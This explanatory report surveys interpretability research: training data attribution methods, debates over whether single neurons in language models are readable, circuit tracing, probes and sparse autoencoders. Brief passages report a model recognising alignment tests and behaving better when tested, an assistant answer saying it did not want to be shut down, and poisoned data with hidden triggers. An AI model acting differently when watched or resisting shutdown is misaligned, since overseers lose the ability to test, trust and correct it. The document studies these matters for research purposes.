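Feature attribution only measures the influence of text in the prompt, but a language model's output also depends on what it learned in training. Training data attribution estimates which training examples made an output more or less likely. Software can now find training text matching an answer in seconds. Measuring which texts caused the answer is much harder, and accurate results have so far been limited to small models or a final stage of training.

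The older idea was to explain a prediction by showing the training examples behind it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a simple classifier on about 20,000 records of diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the classifier then made mistakes about many children in the test data. The cause wasn't obvious from the classifier's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers estimated which training records had most affected one of these mistakes, the four children's records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

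### How an influence function works

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for each of 20,000 examples would take 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang instead used the influence function, a tool from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

Training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is on one example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives the real text a low probability. Suppose training has found the best weights. If we then make one example, z, count slightly more by adding ε times its loss to the average, the best weights move by a small amount, Δ.

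At a minimum the slope is zero, so the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) was zero before the change. Moving the weights by Δ changes that gradient by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table that records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. At the new minimum, this change has to cancel the pull of the extra example:

HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

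The loss on a test case changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test case:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the training example pushes the weights to change, and ∇L(test) describes how the test loss changes when the weights do. The ᵀ means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. If changing a weight would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, one more example can barely move it.

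Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts the same repayment time for every loan. It was trained on 100 loans that took five years to repay on average, so it predicts five. One of these training loans took nine years, and the test loan took six. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients are 5 − 9 = −4 for the nine-year loan and 5 − 6 = −1 for the test loan, and the Hessian is 1. The influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−4) = −4. It is negative because giving the nine-year loan more weight would reduce the test loss.

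Deleting an example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, where n is the number of examples. The formula predicts that deleting the nine-year loan would raise the test loss by 0.04. When the model is retrained without that loan, it predicts 4.96 years and the test loss rises by 0.041. Some researchers reverse the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to earlier text models, uses a positive score to mean that deleting the example would lower the model's confidence.

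The estimates also worked on real models, as long as they were small. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples.

### What breaks when the model is large

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.8 million entries for the network with 2,616 weights, and 2.7 × 10²¹ for a model with 52 billion weights. The larger matrix is far too big to store, let alone invert.

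The derivation also assumes that training ended at a single point where the loss is lowest. Large networks have many settings that fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers can make it invertible by damping, which adds a small constant to its diagonal. But the result no longer estimates what retraining would do.

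Post-training is another difficulty, because the formula describes one stage of training with one loss, while a chatbot has gone through several stages with different goals. The model might have learned a fact from a pre-training text and then learned to mention it to loan applicants from a post-training example.

### Estimates for models with up to 52 billion weights

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to overcome the problem of size. The researchers, working with Anthropic, studied four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while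 the two smaller ones have a million each.

The researchers then scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a fraction of the training data. In one case, they looked for the passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. The top passages for the smallest model only shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", while those for the largest model shared its theme. The most influential passage for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal talks with the crew who are about to leave it.

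On the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But single passages rarely scored above 0.1, and a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the passage would make the answer about 11% more probable. Most answers therefore seem to come from the combined effect of many texts. If the bank's tool counts short job contracts against applicants, there may be no single document they could point to, and a list of the ten most influential documents would be misleading.

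Word order mattered more than the researchers expected. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that names Washington before the office would have almost no influence.

These findings depend on estimates that nobody checked by retraining the model, which would have taken too much computing. Instead, Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC predicted the way the model would change if it were pushed to fit one passage while its weights and other outputs stayed close to where they were. EK-FAC did about as well as an older, much slower method. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test how well this substitute reflects real training. They also analyzed only pre-trained models, although many of the answers came from a larger, post-trained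 assistant. The results suggest how the model became able to produce a response, but can't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

### Simple similarity can look better than influence

A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which have about seven billion weights each, and compared three influence estimates with representation similarity, a much simpler method that picks the training examples whose activations inside the network are closest to those for the test case.

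In one task, researchers mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless training data, then took a harmful answer from the resulting model and checked whether each method ranked a harmful example first. All the methods did well when half the data was harmful. When only 8% was, the best influence estimate succeeded 7% of the time on Llama, compared with 98% for similarity, and 21% on Mistral, compared with 96%. Similarity also did best at finding examples of the same type of question or with the same hidden trigger phrase.

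But these tests assume that the most influential examples resemble the test case, which favors a method that looks for resemblance. Li and colleagues also trained new models on the examples each method had selected. Similarity did better on two of three datasets and about the same on the third. This shows which examples are useful for training, but it doesn't show which ones caused a particular answer. Li and colleagues also left out EK-FAC.

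The paper gives three reasons for the failures: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a flaw in the definition of influence. To support the third, it reports that fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's weights by the same distance, yet harmful requests succeeded 91% of the time after the harmful data and 0.5% after the harmless data. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the influence formula uses the direction in which weights move as well as the distance.

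### Match, support and cause

Suppose the bank's tool writes, "A missed payment stays on your credit file for six years." Someone who finds a related text in the training data could make any of three claims about that text.

| Claim | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The text contains the same words | Search the training data |
| Support | The text gives good reason to believe the statement | Read the text and judge its reliability |
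| Cause | Without the text, the model would have been less likely to write the statement | Train again without the text and compare |

A document can contain an answer's exact wording, support its claim, or affect whether the model gives that answer, and each can be true without the others. A forum post might quote the sentence only to call it a myth, while an official guide might support it in different words. If a thousand pages state the same rule, deleting any one of them would probably not change the answer, even if that page contains the exact sentence. A text can also support an answer when the model never trained on it, so a search tool's citations can be useful without explaining what the model learned.

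The clearest example of matching is OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases both its OLMo models and their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The tool sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

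Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation, which ends in 210, appears word for word in its post-training data. The model may have memorized the line, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would have written the same thing.

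Matching also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first 30 to 45 percentage points less often than a competing method, because each new name interrupted the match.

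### Testing the estimates by retraining

The most direct test of a causal claim is to retrain the model. In the standard version, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the model's loss on a test case. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 0 is no better than chance.

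This takes a lot of training. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trained a model with half a billion weights 100 times per dataset, each time on a different subset. Methods can score poorly even on small models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its new method scored only 0.11 on a language model with 14 million weights, even after a wide search for the best settings.

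The best result comes from Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025). Their method goes back through the training run one step at a time and calculates exactly how the weight given to each example affected the final loss. It doesn't use the Hessian, and it works whether or not training reached a minimum. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on instructions and predicted the effect of deleting a random 1% of the examples. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of actual retraining, while those of EK-FAC and TRAK, another established method, were no better than guessing.

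At least for predicting loss after fine-tuning, the earlier failures seem to come mainly from the approximations rather than the definition of influence. If the definition were the main problem, calculating influence exactly shouldn't have helped so much.

MAGIC also has limits. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the order of the data and all other random choices fixed, so that only the deletions could change the result. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, and some training procedures need changes before the method works. It also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the calculation has to be repeated for every new test case. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reduces the computation by estimating influence for many test cases together. Of its two algorithms, the one that reproduced the exact influence values more closely was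 worse at predicting the effects of retraining.

A high score on random deletions doesn't prove that a method can find the source of a particular fact. When two documents teach the same fact, removing one may have little effect because the other remains, and the same can happen with two solved examples in a prompt. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up individual scores can miss such joint effects. A random 1% deletion will also rarely remove every document that states a fact.

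In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem by teaching a four-billion-weight Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45% between the same two conditions. Ordinary word matching did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

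Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure of gradient methods to the standard loss. When a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the usual gradient includes a factor of 1 − p. The gradient for a token predicted with 99% confidence is therefore multiplied by 0.01, even if that token states the fact. Averaging over a whole document then hides the few tokens that matter. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and, in some tests, counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, the two changes together raised the success rate of a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

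They then tested the changes on an existing benchmark of real facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. Deleting TRAK's top-ranked documents reduced accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, the reduction grew from 30% to 46% after both changes. The better methods find documents that affect the model's accuracy, but the model still answered many of the questions correctly without them.

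Two more studies retrained models without selected data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 examples ranked highest. Removing the examples its own method chose raised the loss more than removing those chosen by word matching or two other methods, but the comparison covered only four test passages. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the examples chosen by attribution methods changed a model's factual answers the most.

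*DATE-LM* also compares the methods on practical tasks, and no method was best on all of them. To make word matching less useful for tracing facts, the researchers replaced some names in the training data with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On their largest model, with eight billion weights, the best attribution method ranked 62.6% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 62.5% for representation similarity and 31.3% for word matching. Jiao and colleagues write that attribution consistently beat the simple baselines, but in this test it beat representation similarity by only 0.1 percentage points.

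### What a closed commercial model would require

To use these methods on a commercial model, an investigator would need its weights and the training data from every stage. MAGIC also requires a full record of how training proceeded. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that major developers keep the origins of their data secret. A published summary of the datasets would help an outsider guess what a model might have learned, but it isn't enough to run these methods.

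A model's developer could offer matching fairly cheaply. OLMoTrace runs on one ordinary server with 40 terabytes of disk space and would work for any model whose developer has the full training data. The main obstacle is probably that matches would reveal copyrighted or personal text.

Testing which training data caused an answer would be far more expensive, even for the developer. MAGIC needs several training runs per question, which isn't practical for pre-training a leading model. A company could experiment on a smaller model trained on the same data, but Grosse and colleagues found that patterns of influence change with model size. Companies may have their own reasons to invest in cheaper methods, such as choosing training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution by whether it helps developers make that choice.

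Tracing is easier for the later stages of training. If a software firm fine-tuned the bank's tool on lending documents and suspects that one batch made it too strict, the firm can repeat the fine-tuning without that batch and compare the decisions. It should do this several times because training involves chance. This would show whether the batch caused the extra refusals, but not what the base model had already learned about borrowers.

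## Can single neurons and circuits be read in a large model?

Retraining a model without some of its data can show where it learned something, but not how the finished network uses what it learned. To learn that, researchers study neurons, the network's basic computing units, and circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable step of a computation. This worked on parts of an early image network, but most researchers later concluded that single neurons in language models were too confusing to read. Studies from October and November 2026 suggest that they gave up too early. For many neurons in current models, a short description captures what they do, at least when they fire strongly. But nobody has yet combined such descriptions into a full account of how a large model produces an answer.

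### Neurons in image networks

A neuron takes numbers from earlier parts of the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when this number is large. To learn what a neuron does, researchers collect the inputs that make it fire most strongly and name what they have in common. They then use the weights to see which earlier neurons feed into it and which later ones it affects.

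A team that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata used this method on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Their findings included neurons that detect curves and a neuron that detects cars, which took its input from earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights were higher for windows at the top of the image and wheels at the bottom, so a person could read the circuit as a rough definition of a car.

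But many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one fired on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars (AISafety.info, *what are polysemantic neurons*). *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as an obstacle to the whole project. If the cat-and-car neuron feeds into a later neuron, the weight between them doesn't show whether the later neuron uses the information about cats, cars, or both.

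### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by using a different but overlapping combination of neuron activations for each feature.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three features to represent: missed payments, football and French text. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, so each feature is a direction in that plane. Three directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the network spaces them 120 degrees apart:

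| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Football | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| French text | −1.00 | 0 |

Neuron 1 fires equally on missed payments and football, so its activation alone can't distinguish them, but the network can do so by using both neurons. To score a feature, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adds the results. For a text that only mentions a missed payment, the activations are 0.50 and 0.87, and the scores are 1.0 for missed payments and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the network treats negative scores as zero, only the correct feature, missed payments, has a positive score.

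For a text about both missed payments and football, the activations are 1.00 and 0, and each of the two features scores only 0.5. When all three features are present, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. A real network has thousands of neurons, enough for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so any two features interfere much less than in this example.

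If language models store information this way, the neuron is the wrong unit to read, and investigators have to find the directions first. Early evidence suggested that they do, since one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to interpret neurons in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron fired, described the neuron in a sentence or so, and then predicted its activations from the description alone. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. When a description predicts activations poorly, the neuron may have no single function, or GPT-4 may have described it badly.

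### Circuit tracing and attribution graphs

Many researchers responded by training a second network to separate the overlapping features. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known example. In 2025, Anthropic used a related type of network to trace circuits in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

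A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons. The researchers trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using a few active features out of millions. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLP layers with these features. They held the attention weights fixed and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce. One feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product:

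effect of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows running from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the next token of the answer. Software removes the weak arrows, and researchers group features with similar meanings by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute and not Claude, they then change the same features inside Claude and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

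In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before it started the second line.

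These are good explanations because the researchers tested them by intervening in the model, but they cover little of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, a graph captures only a fraction of the computation. In the methods paper, a smaller model whose MLP layers were all replaced by features chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to one token over another, because the attention weights are fixed.

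A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, but the bank's loan officer pastes in several pages. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and was choosing problems where it could measure practical progress.

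### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay arguing that the field had misread its own evidence. He writes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that researchers can study the neurons of modern language models without first untangling them. He wants AI agents to run the experiments because there are far too many neurons for people to examine.

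Cammarata's evidence from image networks is the most direct. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that lack of space forces networks to pack unrelated things together, because the smallest versions should then have done so the most.

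Cammarata also reinterprets the two standard examples. In the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage. This is easy to test, because the neuron should then also fire on a V shape in a picture with no cat or car.

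For language models, he has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

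Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

The 90% figure depends on judgment. An auditor must decide how strong an activation has to be to count, and how closely related two things must be to count as one function. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected to him. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when "boat" was about to come next. The auditing tool had missed this because it checked only the preceding text. He asks readers to treat the score as a rough guide.

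The gap between 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 therefore doesn't show that neurons have become 50 times more readable, because the two audits used different models, tools and standards. The older descriptions had to predict activations numerically, while the newer figure measures whether a neuron's jobs seem to belong together. Someone who looks hard enough can find a link between almost any two things, so a link found after the fact is weak evidence unless it also predicts something new.

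### The replies

Christopher Potts of Stanford University replied that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

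Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right because they measure different things. A network could have millions of neurons with clear individual roles while nobody understands how they work together to produce a particular output.

Potts's objection was fairer in October than it is now. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has Cammarata as a coauthor and tests whether descriptions predict what neurons do. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons (the experts) for each token. AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, and a separate judge model received only the description:

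| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations | The model's loss rises by 2.9% |
| Tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

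Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% less impressive. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out most random passages, but might struggle with passages about Utah. The last two tests are better evidence because they are harder to pass with a vague description. The descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the highest and lowest 3%, where neurons have most of their effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

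Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so independent evidence is valuable. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship program, provided independent evidence on November 23.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. It pushes the model toward the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time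 or less. This is a share of cases, not neurons, so it doesn't confirm the 90% figure, but it does suggest that the older studies made neurons look more confusing by examining only their inputs.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons can be useful without a complete theory of the network. Neurons chosen by what makes them fire and what they contribute generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model.

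The remaining difficulty is that each answer involves many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number that had to stay on rose about 20-fold, because the largest model has far more neurons. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

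The connections may also be harder to read than the neurons. Neurons pass information through the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition probably exists in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata is right about neurons, but following a signal from one neuron to the next still requires separating it from overlapping signals.

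### An experiment that could decide

Potts objects to the hunch that a neuron's functions really belong together. To test that hunch, researchers could pick neurons at random, have agents describe them from one set of texts, and freeze the descriptions. Judges would use the descriptions to predict the neurons' activations on new texts, including near misses such as Utah for the Colorado neuron. The same agents would also describe random mixtures of neurons. If judges could predict the mixtures' activations just as well, the agents would be good at finding patterns in anything, and the neurons would have no special status.

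Hilton's objection has to be tested on the whole network, whereas Tigges and colleagues measured how well a description could stand in for a single neuron. Researchers could instead replace the activations of every neuron in a layer with ones predicted from the neurons' descriptions, do the same for several layers, and measure how much of the model's ability remains. If most of it remains, the descriptions capture most of what those neurons do. Hilton's pessimism would be justified if each description is accurate but the model stops working, because that would mean either that small errors add up or that the important information is in combinations of neurons.

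This would take a lot of compute, since a judge model has to predict every neuron's activation on every token, so it makes sense to start with a small model. Outsiders can run it only on models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, but that at least some of the work should transfer.

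### Models trained to be readable

Another option is to build a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace.

The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. One task was to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another tells single marks from double ones. An attention step then copies the type of mark from the start of the text to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, but not when they removed the circuit itself. Across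 the tasks, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, so a model that would normally cost $1 million to train would cost at least $100 million. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For now, the approach is more useful for studying how transformers can solve small problems than for building a loan officer's assistant.

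The startup Guide Labs chose a less resource-intensive compromise for Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model it released in February 2026. Just before the model outputs a token, its internal state has to pass through a layer of concepts. About 33,000 of these come from labels the developers supplied, and the model learned about 100,000 more during training. A remainder holds information the concepts don't capture. Because the last step is a sum, software can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score.

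Guide Labs reports that its model performs in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests the concept layer reduces performance only modestly, but the models differ in other ways too. Measuring the reduction properly would require a model trained with the same data and computing but no concept layer. The concept scores might show that "missed payments" made "decline" more likely, but an ordinary transformer still calculates how active each concept is, and the scores don't explain that calculation.

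## Do probes and sparse autoencoders tell us more than simpler methods?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. A bank could use one to check whether its lending tool represents an applicant's age, which takes little compute and doesn't require understanding the whole network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to list everything the activations represent. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, SAEs usually do no better than probes and other simple methods. SAEs seem more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but the evidence comes from a small number of cases.

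### How a linear probe works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the tool's activations reveal that an applicant is under 25. The auditor runs the model on 1,000 application letters, half of them from applicants under 25, and saves the activations for each letter's last token at a chosen layer. The last token is used because by then the model has processed the whole letter. This gives each letter a list of a few thousand numbers, x, and a label of 1 if the applicant is under 25 and 0 otherwise.

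A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(under 25) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the fitting procedure, finds the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. If there were only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −0.5, the sum would be 1.4 and the probability 0.80. The auditor then tests the probe on new letters. The usual score is the AUC, the measure also used in the test of language models as loan classifiers.

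A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about age, but not that the model uses it to make its recommendation. Many letters mention a date of birth, and a network's activations retain a lot of information about the text it processes. Much of the high AUC may also come from the probe itself, since a classifier with thousands of weights can learn patterns that the model doesn't use.

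Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, check for the second problem. The auditor trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. For example, the auditor might toss a coin for each home town, so that every applicant from Leeds is "red" and every applicant from York is "blue". A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing towns. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the meaningless ones. A probe that gets 93% on age and 55% on the coin tosses is much better evidence about the network than one that gets 95% and 90%, which is weak evidence because such a probe can learn almost anything.

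To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene. One way is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and let the rest of the model run:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

Here d is the list of weights, scaled to have length 1. If x is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then x · d is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. Suppose replacing x with x′ lowers the probability of "decline" for young applicants from 0.8 to 0.3, while removing random directions barely changes it. The model then probably relies on age, or on something closely tied to it, such as a short credit history. If the probability doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may store age in other directions too, and other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove. Nanda, Engels and colleagues list this "self-repair" among the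 obstacles to full reverse engineering.

Researchers can also add or subtract a direction to change a model's behavior, which is called steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference during the tests. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. This is evidence that the model used the information that it was being tested, although any such edit can have side effects that are hard to rule out.

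### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only the concept that its labels describe. An SAE needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. The idea depends on the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

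Encode: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decode: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations

The encoder multiplies the activations x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and applies f, which typically sets negative results to zero. This gives z, the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by that feature's strength and adds up the results. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features.

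The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why the second term matters. The directions were (0.50, 0.87) for missed payments, (0.50, −0.87) for football and (−1, 0) for French text. If a text mentions only a missed payment, the strengths (1, 0, 0) rebuild its activations exactly. But so do (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is the correct one. Some newer SAEs, of which TopK is the best known, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

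*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Nobody can label that many features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system for this. Like OpenAI's project on GPT-2's neurons, it has a model describe each feature and then scores the description.

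### SAEs lose to simple methods on known concepts

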